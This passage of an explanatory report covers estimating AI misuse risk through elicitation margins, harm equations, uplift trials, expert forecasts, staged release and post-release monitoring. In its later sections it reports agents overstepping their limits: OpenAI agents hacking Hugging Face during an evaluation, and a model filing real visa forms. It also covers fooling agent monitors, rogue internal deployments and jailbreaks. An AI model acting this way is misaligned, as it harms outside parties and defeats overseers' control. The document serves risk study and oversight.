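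AISI's elicitation protocol could help build a better record. Researchers who follow it set a proper baseline, choose their method of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test answers out of the elicitation material, and check for obvious faults before trusting a low score. AISI's researchers also report failed techniques in the same format as successful ones. A collection of such reports would show how often a serious second attempt improves on the first, and by how much, without the bias towards striking cases. It would still cover only techniques that someone had tried.

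The margin can also depend on which attackers the developer is worried about. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. An expert red team's results may need no extra margin for a novice with a chat window, who will probably get less out of the model than the team did, but they could greatly underestimate what a well-funded state could get out of it.

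### Why the gap grows after release

The methods available to users keep improving after a model is tested, so the margin a developer needs grows over time. Suppose better methods raise the success rate on some task by 20% every three months. A margin of 1.2 would be enough for the first three months, but the developer would need a margin of about 9 after three years. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast this growth, since what a model can do today with expensive methods is a guide to what later models may do more easily.

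If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the margin has to last only until the next round of tests. The developer can repeat the tests with the latest methods and restrict access if the results get worse, as long as nobody has stolen the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, doesn't have this option. Users can fine-tune the model, remove its safety training and combine it with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. No red team can stand in for everyone who works on machine learning, so the argument from substitution fails. The developer also can't recall the copies, so the first margin has to cover every method that anyone will find while people still use the model.

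## From model outputs to harm in the world

A developer that knew exactly how often its model would give a dangerous answer after release still wouldn't know how much harm would follow. That also depends on what people do with the answers. Expected harm over a given period is a product of five factors:

expected harm = N × m × a × s × d.

N is the number of conversations, m is the misbehaviour rate, a is the share of people receiving a bad answer who act on it, s is the share of those who succeed in causing harm, and d is the average damage per success. The harm rate per conversation is m × a × s. Testing before release mainly helps estimate m, while a, s and d depend on people and institutions outside the company.

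If a model's misbehaviour rate m is exactly 1 in 100,000, a release of one billion conversations will produce about 10,000 bad answers. If 0.1% to 1% of the people who receive them act on them, 1% to 10% of those people succeed, and the average success does $100,000 to $1 million of damage, the expected harm could be anywhere from $10,000 to $10 million, even though the developer knows m exactly.

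Each share has to describe the people who reached that step, not all recipients. In a hypothetical case, 1% of recipients are skilled and determined. Half of them act, and 20% of those who act succeed. Among the other 99%, one in 1,000 acts, and one in 1,000 of those succeeds. Averaged over all recipients, the chance of acting is about 0.6%, and the chance of succeeding if they acted is about 0.3%. Multiplying these averages gives 18 successes per million bad answers, but the true figure is about 1,000 per million because most of the people who act are in the skilled group.

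### Turning a benchmark score into a risk

Most safety benchmarks measure only one of these factors. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels.

Yu and colleagues show how to add some of the missing factors, such as how often users make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet failed to refuse 17.4% of requests for sexual content and 15.3% of requests involving violence or extremism, so the two problems look similar in size. But in WildChat, the public collection of conversations, 5.9% of requests are sexual and only 0.8% are violent or extremist. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives about 1,030 and 120 bad answers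 per 100,000 requests. The calculation assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on the benchmark's prompts. It also undermines their suggestion that a benchmark's failure rate can be treated as a lower bound on risk in use, because the 17.4% failure rate for sexual content corresponds to bad answers on only about 1% of all requests.

Their second example estimates what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests. They round every factor to a power of ten or half a power:

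- 1% of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) produce copyrighted text.
- 1% of requests are jailbreak attempts.
- One violation in 1,000 ends in court.
- The platform receives about three million requests a year.
- A typical court award is about $32,000.

The product is roughly $10,000 a year, or one lawsuit about every three years.

That result understates the expected cost. Awards in the data mostly range from $345 to $2.9 million, and Yu and colleagues deliberately used a typical award so that rare large ones would not dominate, but an expected value has to include those large awards. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost is closer to $130,000 a year.

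Some safety researchers reject this kind of arithmetic for AI because, they argue, failures come from interactions between people, organisations and software rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers have the same problem and still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude. That use seems reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a bound.

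### Combining uncertain factors

In the example of the billion conversations, the top of the range for each of three factors was ten times the bottom. If all three are at the bottom together or at the top together, the range for the product is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 times. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the extremes rarely coincide, and the overall ratio R follows from the separate ratios r₁, r₂ and so on:

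log R = √((log r₁)² + (log r₂)² + …).

If each of the three ratios is ten, the base-ten logarithm of R is √3, or about 1.73, so R is about 54. The range for expected harm narrows from $10,000–$10 million to about $43,000–$2.3 million.

The same formula gives the value of better testing. If m is also uncertain by a factor of ten, R is 100, and measuring m perfectly reduces R to 54. But if the other three factors are each uncertain by a factor of 100, measuring m perfectly only reduces R from about 4,000 to 2,900.

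It is often hard to justify assuming that the errors in the factors are independent. When one expert estimates every factor, a pessimistic view of attackers will raise all the estimates. The factors can also share a cause. If a model's instructions work better in practice than the developer thinks, more people may act on them, more may succeed, and each success may do more damage. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, the combined uncertainty grows from 54-fold to about 280-fold. With a correlation of 1, it grows to 1,000-fold.

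Without evidence that the factors are independent, the range has to start from 1,000, and even that may be too narrow. If each factor has a 95% range, the product's range is guaranteed to be right only 85% of the time. Guaranteeing 95% for the product requires a Bonferroni-corrected range of 98.3% for each factor. Damage is the hardest factor to bound because its range also depends on an assumed limit on the largest possible loss.

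### When attackers choose the inputs

For accidents, the misbehaviour rate describes how a model responds to a certain mix of conversations, and testers can sample that mix. Attackers, however, choose their inputs, keep whatever works and may share it. A model might refuse nearly every harmful request but answer half the time when the request has one unusual phrasing. Its misbehaviour rate is close to zero until someone finds the phrasing. Once someone publishes it, an attacker needs two tries on average. The rate therefore depends on how many attackers know the phrasing, even if the model stays the same. Testers have no fixed distribution to sample from, so the rule of three can't bound the rate.

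*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers, so N can grow with s. Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Defenders respond to such changes, and last year's figures can't account for those responses.

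Testers can instead give a range for the time, money and skill that a given kind of attacker needs to get a dangerous answer. If a red team succeeds after 30 hours, a similar attacker needs at most about 30 hours. The lower end of the range is much less certain, because someone else may find a quicker way.

Failed attempts still provide some evidence about attackers who resemble the testers. If ten independent teams work for 100 hours each and all fail, then with 95% confidence at most 26% of such teams would succeed in that time. This is weak reassurance if there are many attackers. Even if only 2% of teams would succeed, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 would, and if that team publishes its method, everyone else may be able to use it. A statement about the effort an attack requires should therefore give the attackers' skill, budget and access, the number of attackers it allows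 for, and the date.

The harm equation could account for effort by including the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Murray and colleagues considered adding this factor but left it out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models. Their figures therefore apply to attackers with unrestricted access.

### Risk models built from expert estimates

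Murray and colleagues, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to quantify the whole path from model outputs to harm for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each of their risk models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, given that the previous step succeeded. To estimate how AI changes these numbers, experts judge what attackers could do with an AI model that can solve a particular task from a cybersecurity benchmark.

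The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, required 50 such judgements from each expert, so the researchers collected human estimates only for that one. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

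The ransomware scenario had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is about 11 times too low. The human and simulated estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. The human estimates also had such a long upper tail that their mean was above the 75th percentile.

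Expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine risk models and lower in the other two, which covered ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower losses partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges for attacks with AI were narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for attacks without it. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, so whether AI appears to raise or lower the risk can depend on the shape of the range. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

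Each simulated outcome takes all its factors from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic throughout produces a high total. Mixing factors from different experts would wrongly make such totals rare. Using one expert per outcome preserves correlations within that person's answers but can't correct an error that all nine experts share. The risk models also leave out how defenders might respond, and they work poorly for attacks that nobody carries out today, which have a baseline of zero.

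Other work takes a similar approach. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors through conditional probabilities, to set numerical risk thresholds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out SaferAI's general method, which is meant to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The method relies on expert estimates because historical data are scarce.

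### Trials that measure uplift

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. Uplift is the change in what people can do when they have access to an AI model, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

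The control group can use ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a test of the model alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold one. If a trial finds no significant difference, the researchers should test whether the uplift is below a limit they set in advance.

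The ratio U must be reported with the baseline success rate, because the number of extra successes is attempts × baseline success rate × (U − 1). In 1,000 attempts, doubling the success rate from 10% to 20% adds 100 successes, while raising it fivefold from 0.1% to 0.5% adds four. For a similar reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that well-resourced states may gain less than novices in relative terms, but that even a modest gain for these states could matter more.

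Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, as a sign that the model has created a new threat. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can easily occur by chance. If the true success rate is 1% both with and without the model, a trial with 75 people in each group has a 25% chance of producing one.

The largest published trial in a physical laboratory shows how uncertain estimates of AI's effect can be. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks modelled on virus research. About half could use leading AI models with some safeguards off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio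 of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Whether the trial was large enough depends on how much uplift would matter. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, about 60 people per group would give a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase. This trial had more than that. The same chance of detecting a doubling would require about 530 per group. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, which would have made smaller effects easier to detect. After the trial, they pooled results from all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

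Results on computer-based tasks were very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's. The two trials measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing such estimates directly. But a regulator who had seen only the computer-based result could easily have overestimated what novices would achieve in a laboratory.

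Safe stand-in tasks will always leave a gap of this kind, because nobody can ethically run the real ones. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a stand-in that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave almost three-quarters of it unexplained.

The laboratory result could overstate or understate what real novices would achieve. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. But 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and more practised users might have got better help.

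The result also describes models from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Repeating the trial for every release would be difficult. METR (2026) puts its cost at $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

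Amazon ran a larger trial that used written plans instead of laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The researchers found material uplift only in the radiological domain. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test.

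The three negative findings are weaker than the number of participants suggests. An improvement counted as material only if it remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new plans and revisions of old ones, so a model that helped a great deal with new plans but not with revisions would have produced a negative finding. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on strict corrections here, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

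Developers' own trials are often even less informative. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that one series of these trials produced small-sample estimates without confidence intervals, and that both an apparent rise towards a twofold uplift and a later fall may be noise.

### How far to trust expert estimates

For some factors, expert judgement is the only source. Nobody can run a trial to measure how many people would carry out an attack, or a realistic trial of how a state's best hackers would use a model. Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates, and argue that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. A developer who leaves a factor out of the calculation still makes a judgement about it, because releasing the model means implicitly deciding that the product of all the factors is small enough.

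The first argument against relying on experts is their record of predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they came out.

| Forecasters | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
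| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The whole group's median estimate for success with AI was five times too high. The specialists closest to the subject did worst, though the groups are small. In Amazon's trial, the experts who graded the biological plans estimated that the plans had, on average, at least a 7% chance of delivering a weapon. That looks high compared with the 5.2% of novices who completed three laboratory tasks with everything supplied, although the participants and tasks differed.

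These errors were discovered because the trial produced a result within months. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A year without an outbreak would favour the 0.005% forecast over the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.01. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 300 such years, if the risk stayed constant. Incident records gathered after release can eventually test estimates for common harms, but not for events like this.

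Choosing experts by how well they predict outcomes that can be checked helps only a little. The 15 people who best predicted the trial had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, and the 75th percentile of their forecasts was still about 70 times the 25th. Forecasts moved closer together after people saw the trial's results and each other's answers. The new evidence may have made the forecasts more accurate, but people who see each other's answers can also converge on the same mistake.

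The spread among experts therefore isn't a reliable uncertainty interval, and a developer should print the separate estimates next to any combined figure. Some decisions can be made without estimating the uncertain factors. If a safeguard halves the rate of accidental bad answers, and the remaining bad answers reach the same kinds of people, expected harm falls by half whatever the values of a, s and d. But if an attacker can keep trying, halving the success rate of each attempt may only double the number of attempts.

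## What monitoring after release can add

A released model is used on the real deployment distribution, which testers can only approximate, and in far more conversations than they can run. If the billion conversations in our example take a year, the model will have about 2.7 million a day, and more in its first hour than in all 100,000 tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), gives three reasons to keep measuring a model in use: to check that it works as expected in real conditions, to track outputs that nobody foresaw, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings.

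After release, nobody carefully grades every conversation, so the value of a record with no observed failures depends on what share of failures the developer would have noticed.

### Clean records from an imperfect monitor

Suppose a monitor catches a share d of failures, and people review its flags so that false alarms don't count. As with a grader that misses some bad outputs, the upper bound after N conversations without a detected failure is

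3/(dN).

If a monitor catches 10% of failures and detects none in 100 million conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 300 failures, compared with 30,000 at the upper bound from the tests before release. The monitor gives a lower bound even though it misses 90% of failures, because it covers 1,000 times as many conversations as the tests.

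If d could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the same clean record could give a bound anywhere from 3 in a million to 6 in 100 million. A valid bound has to use the lowest value of d, here 1%. If the monitor might miss some kind of failure completely, the record gives no bound for that kind.

Random audits remove part of this uncertainty. If the developer audits a random 1% of the 100 million conversations with a grader that catches 90% of failures, d is 0.9% and the bound is about 3.3 in a million. This is 11 times the bound from the 10% monitor, but it is easier to defend because the developer sets the audit rate and has to estimate only the grader's catch rate.

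A developer can measure d directly by planting failures and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 45 of 50, then with 95% confidence it catches at least 80% of failures like those. Real failures may be harder to spot, especially if a model tries to hide them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the monitors Anthropic uses on its own AI agents with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The detection rate therefore depends on what the monitor can read as well as how well it judges it.

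Comparing two separate sources of reports can also help estimate d. Suppose a classifier finds 40 confirmed failures and users report 20, including 10 that the classifier had already found. The classifier caught half of the failures users reported, which suggests that d is about 50% and that there were about 80 failures in total. But users may tend to notice the same failures that a classifier finds easily, in which case d is lower and the total higher. This method also needs some failures to compare, so it can't help interpret a clean record.

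### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a small group first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. The upper bound then determines how fast it may expand. After n clean conversations the bound is 3/n, so at that rate a further x conversations would produce 3x/n failures on average. If the developer allows at most B expected failures per stage, then

3x/n ≤ B, so x ≤ Bn/3.

A clean stage of this size raises the total from n to n(1 + B/3). Going from 100,000 conversations to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, so it takes log(10,000) / log(1 + B/3) stages, rounded up.

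| Expected failures allowed per stage (B) | Growth in total conversations per clean stage | Stages needed | Average failures before the release ends, at the worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 97 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2 times | 14 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 11 times | 4 | 4.7 |

For the last column, the developer ends the release after the first stage with a failure. The average includes cases where the model fails the initial tests and never reaches users. If the developer went straight from 100,000 clean tests to a billion conversations, the average at the worst failure rate would be about 3,700 failures. Four stages give most of the benefit, and going from four to 97 prevents fewer than four more failures on average.

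These numbers are based on the assumptions that every failure is detected before the next stage begins, that the failure rate stays constant, and that later users resemble earlier ones. The last assumption is often false, because the first users tend to be staff or enthusiasts. If monitoring detects only 10% of failures after release, each stage adds a tenth as much evidence. With B = 3, the developer then needs 73 stages instead of 14, and the worst-case average rises to about ten failures.

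Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) develop a related method for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They ask how much further a system can operate before the probability of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, and call this distance the "confidence horizon". Every period of safe operation extends it. Like the staged release above, their model treats each use as independent and equally likely to fail, but it also uses a partial prior belief.

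Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model never fails in a specified way, and assumes nothing about the other 10%. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance of a failure is at most 2.6% in the next 100,000 conversations and at most 7.3% in the next million. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of failure, the horizon is about 310,000 conversations. A model that handles a billion conversations a year would reach that number in under three hours. Bishop and colleagues similarly point out that the horizon, measured in calendar time, grows more slowly for an expanding fleet of cars than for a fleet of fixed size.

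Early operation is most informative about severe faults. In Strigini's example of new airliners, where one design in ten has an accident every 100 flights, the risk on the first flight is about one in 1,000. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a design that bad would almost certainly have crashed by then. If the bad designs instead have an accident every 1,000 flights, the risk after the same 1,000 accident-free flights is still about 4 in 100,000.

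### Checking the record repeatedly

If a developer releases a model in stages, calculates a new 95% upper bound on its failure rate after each stage, and stops for good at the first failure, the chance that any of the bounds is too low is at most 5%. Suppose the model's true failure rate is p. The bound drops below p only after about 3/p conversations without a failure, and the model has at most a 5% chance of getting that far. Any bound that is too low must come after that point, so further stages don't raise the chance of error above 5%.

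This protection is lost if the developer recalculates the bound after a failure and continues, for the same reason that it is lost when a failed test is extended. If the checks are scheduled in advance, the Bonferroni correction works here too. With 24 checks, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.2, and a clean stage with B = 3 raises the total by 49% instead of doubling it. The developer then needs all 24 stages to reach a billion conversations, compared with 14 under the stricter rule of stopping permanently after a failure.

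### A vaccine's first year

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms too rare for trials to detect. The US approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on 31 August 1998. A few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk and that the increase was not statistically significant. The package insert still listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and a search term for it was added to the national voluntary reporting system.

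By 7 July 1999 that system had received 15 reports, and the authorities suspended use of the vaccine. A national study then found a raised risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October. By then there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. If most of them had occurred by July, the voluntary reports had picked up only about 15%.

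*Rotavirus Vaccines* reports later estimates of the risk of between one in 4,670 and one in 9,474 vaccinated infants. Intussusception also occurs without vaccination, and *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a background rate of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Among a million vaccinated infants, a risk of one in 10,000 would add 100 cases to the 180 to 560 expected anyway that year. That increase is easy to miss in yearly totals, but the extra cases clustered in the two weeks after a dose.

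New rotavirus vaccines took another eight years. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, the trials for each of the two main successors involved more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and found no such risk. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that monitoring after approval in some countries did find one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. If half of 60,000 infants receive a vaccine, a risk of one in 10,000 adds about three cases, while a risk of one or two in 100,000 adds fewer than one. The much larger trials could detect smaller risks than earlier trials could, but monitoring still found one that was too small for them to detect.

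AI developers can log every conversation on their own servers, so they have better records of use than vaccine makers, but it is harder for them to link use to harm. Doctors can diagnose intussusception, know roughly how often it occurs without the vaccine, and can look up when the patient was last vaccinated. When someone loses their savings after following a chatbot's advice, they may not blame the chatbot or tell its developer, and nobody knows how many similar people would have lost their savings without it.

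### Harms that monitors miss or find late

Delay in discovering harm weakens the evidence most when use is growing quickly. Suppose the total number of conversations doubles every month, and a harm takes three months to come to light. Only the conversations from more than three months ago, an eighth of the total, can be counted as free of harm, so the upper bound on the risk is eight times as high as it would be if all of them counted. If a developer waits three months after each of the 14 stages for B = 3, the release takes three and a half years.

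Poor records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many were dangerous. They show that reliability claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tries to use the logs conservatively. They also point out that a monitor changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nothing goes wrong, braking may still have been unnecessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Likewise, when a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, the developer never sees whether the user would have acted on it.

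The model also changes. If the developer updates it every month, each version gets about 83 million of the billion conversations. If monitoring would catch every failure and finds none, the bound for that version is 3.6 in 100 million, compared with 3 in a billion for a single unchanged model. Evidence from earlier conditions helps only if someone can argue that the new ones are no harsher. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor who has seen 200 clean driving scenarios in new conditions has 84.4% confidence in a car. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 89.9%, where it levels off.

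The failure rate can drift when users or standing instructions change, as OpenAI's production data showed. Setting a monitor to detect a rise sooner also causes more false alarms, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends choosing the balance by weighing the consequences of each. Suppose a monitor normally confirms ten failures a week. An alarm set to go off at 17 failures a week would detect a doubling of the rate in about 1.3 weeks on average, but there would be a 76% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Raising the threshold to 22 would cut that chance to about 4% but increase the average detection time to 2.8 weeks. At 2.7 million conversations a day, the extra week and a half means about 29 million more conversations at the higher failure rate.

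*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate tests for changes in a model's inputs and for falling performance. The distinction is useful for chatbots too, because a change in what people ask can be harmless, and a model can get worse while the questions stay the same. The paper cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

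The developer can't see every use of its model. Business customers may have contracts that keep their conversations private, and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer. For open-weight models, the developer knows neither N nor d, so the monitoring formula can't give a bound. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The paper calls for incident reporting that doesn't depend on the developers. Victims and security firms can report an attack even if nobody logged the conversations behind it, but such reports are little help in estimating how often the model misbehaves.

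### When the first failure is a catastrophe

Releasing in stages limits how many failures occur before the developer stops, but it can't prevent the first one. A model that fails once in 100 million conversations has a 99.9% chance of passing 100,000 tests. Over a billion conversations, it will almost certainly fail at least once, however small the stages are. That may be acceptable if the failure is an ordinary bad answer that the developer can learn from, but if it kills thousands of people, the harm that monitoring was meant to prevent has already happened.

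Setting B very low doesn't solve the problem. With B = 0.01, the release would take 2,768 stages, and there would still be about one catastrophe on average at the worst failure rate. Evidence for a lower rate has to come from something other than the absence of catastrophes.

Near misses are one possible source of evidence. Bishop and colleagues mention "leading indicators" of safety, such as the moments when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver, as opposed to "lagging indicators" such as accidents. Suppose 100 million fully monitored conversations contain no near misses, so that the near-miss rate is at most 3 in 100 million. If at most one near miss in 100 becomes a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is at most 3 in 10 billion. Near misses are still more useful for raising an alarm than for proving safety, because the one in 100 is assumed rather than measured and the calculation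 leaves out catastrophes that give no warning.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For catastrophic harms, the statistical case is stronger for acting before the data are conclusive, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety and a record that isn't clean means a disaster has already happened.

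### How developers monitor models now

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no trusted standards for how to do it. Participants were often unsure what to measure. Information was also scattered, because a company that builds a model may not know how its business customers use it, and some employees use AI at work through personal accounts that their employers can't see.

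Privacy limits what developers can learn from their own traffic. In the study of deployment simulation, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details from conversations before analysing them, and published only aggregate results. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises patterns of use without showing individual conversations. Its designers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, which matters most for rare failures. If such a tool showed only patterns shared by at least 1,000 conversations, for instance, it would hide a failure that occurred in 100 of a billion conversations.

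Agents that act on other computer systems are easier to monitor, because their actions pass through software that can record them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends sending every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends combining automatic detection with human review and user reports, from a system's release until its retirement, and keeping the average time to detection short. In a staged release, each stage can be shorter when detection is faster.

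### Harm during testing and internal use

A model can cause harm before its public release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The agents were taking part in a security evaluation, so the testing harmed an outside company. This incident and the UK AISI incident described earlier show that an agent with access to real systems can carry out a real attack during a test.

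Companies also use their most capable models internally, sometimes long before the public can. METR's *Progress Report* describes an assessment of such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than one assessment per model at its public release.

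The staged-release calculation can include this exposure by treating internal use and testing with real access as the first stages. A developer would then need a bound on the failure rate before it let staff use an agent or gave the agent internet access, and the failures expected in these stages would count towards the same limit.

### Incident reporting

Outsiders learn about most of these failures only if someone reports them. In the United States, no broad law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California has a reporting rule, but state officials said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet its threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If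 We’re Lucky*, argues that EU law covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026. The government processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode in October. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that, as of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report.

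GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which data developers must keep. Aviation offers some support for this approach. Bishop and colleagues note that airlines and manufacturers have had to report serious incidents for decades, and that accident rates have fallen throughout that time. Other changes also made flying safer, so reporting can't explain all of the decline.

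To turn incident reports into a range for the failure rate, a regulator also needs the number of tasks and an estimate of the share of incidents that go unreported. If developers confirm 20 incidents in a billion tasks, the failure rate on those tasks is at least 20 in a billion and could be far higher. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face hack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed, which suggests that the detection rate had been low. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage, and existing databases each use their own criteria. New rules will also change the number of reports. If a reporting duty raises the share of incidents reported from 10% to 50%, reports will rise fivefold even if the models behave as before.

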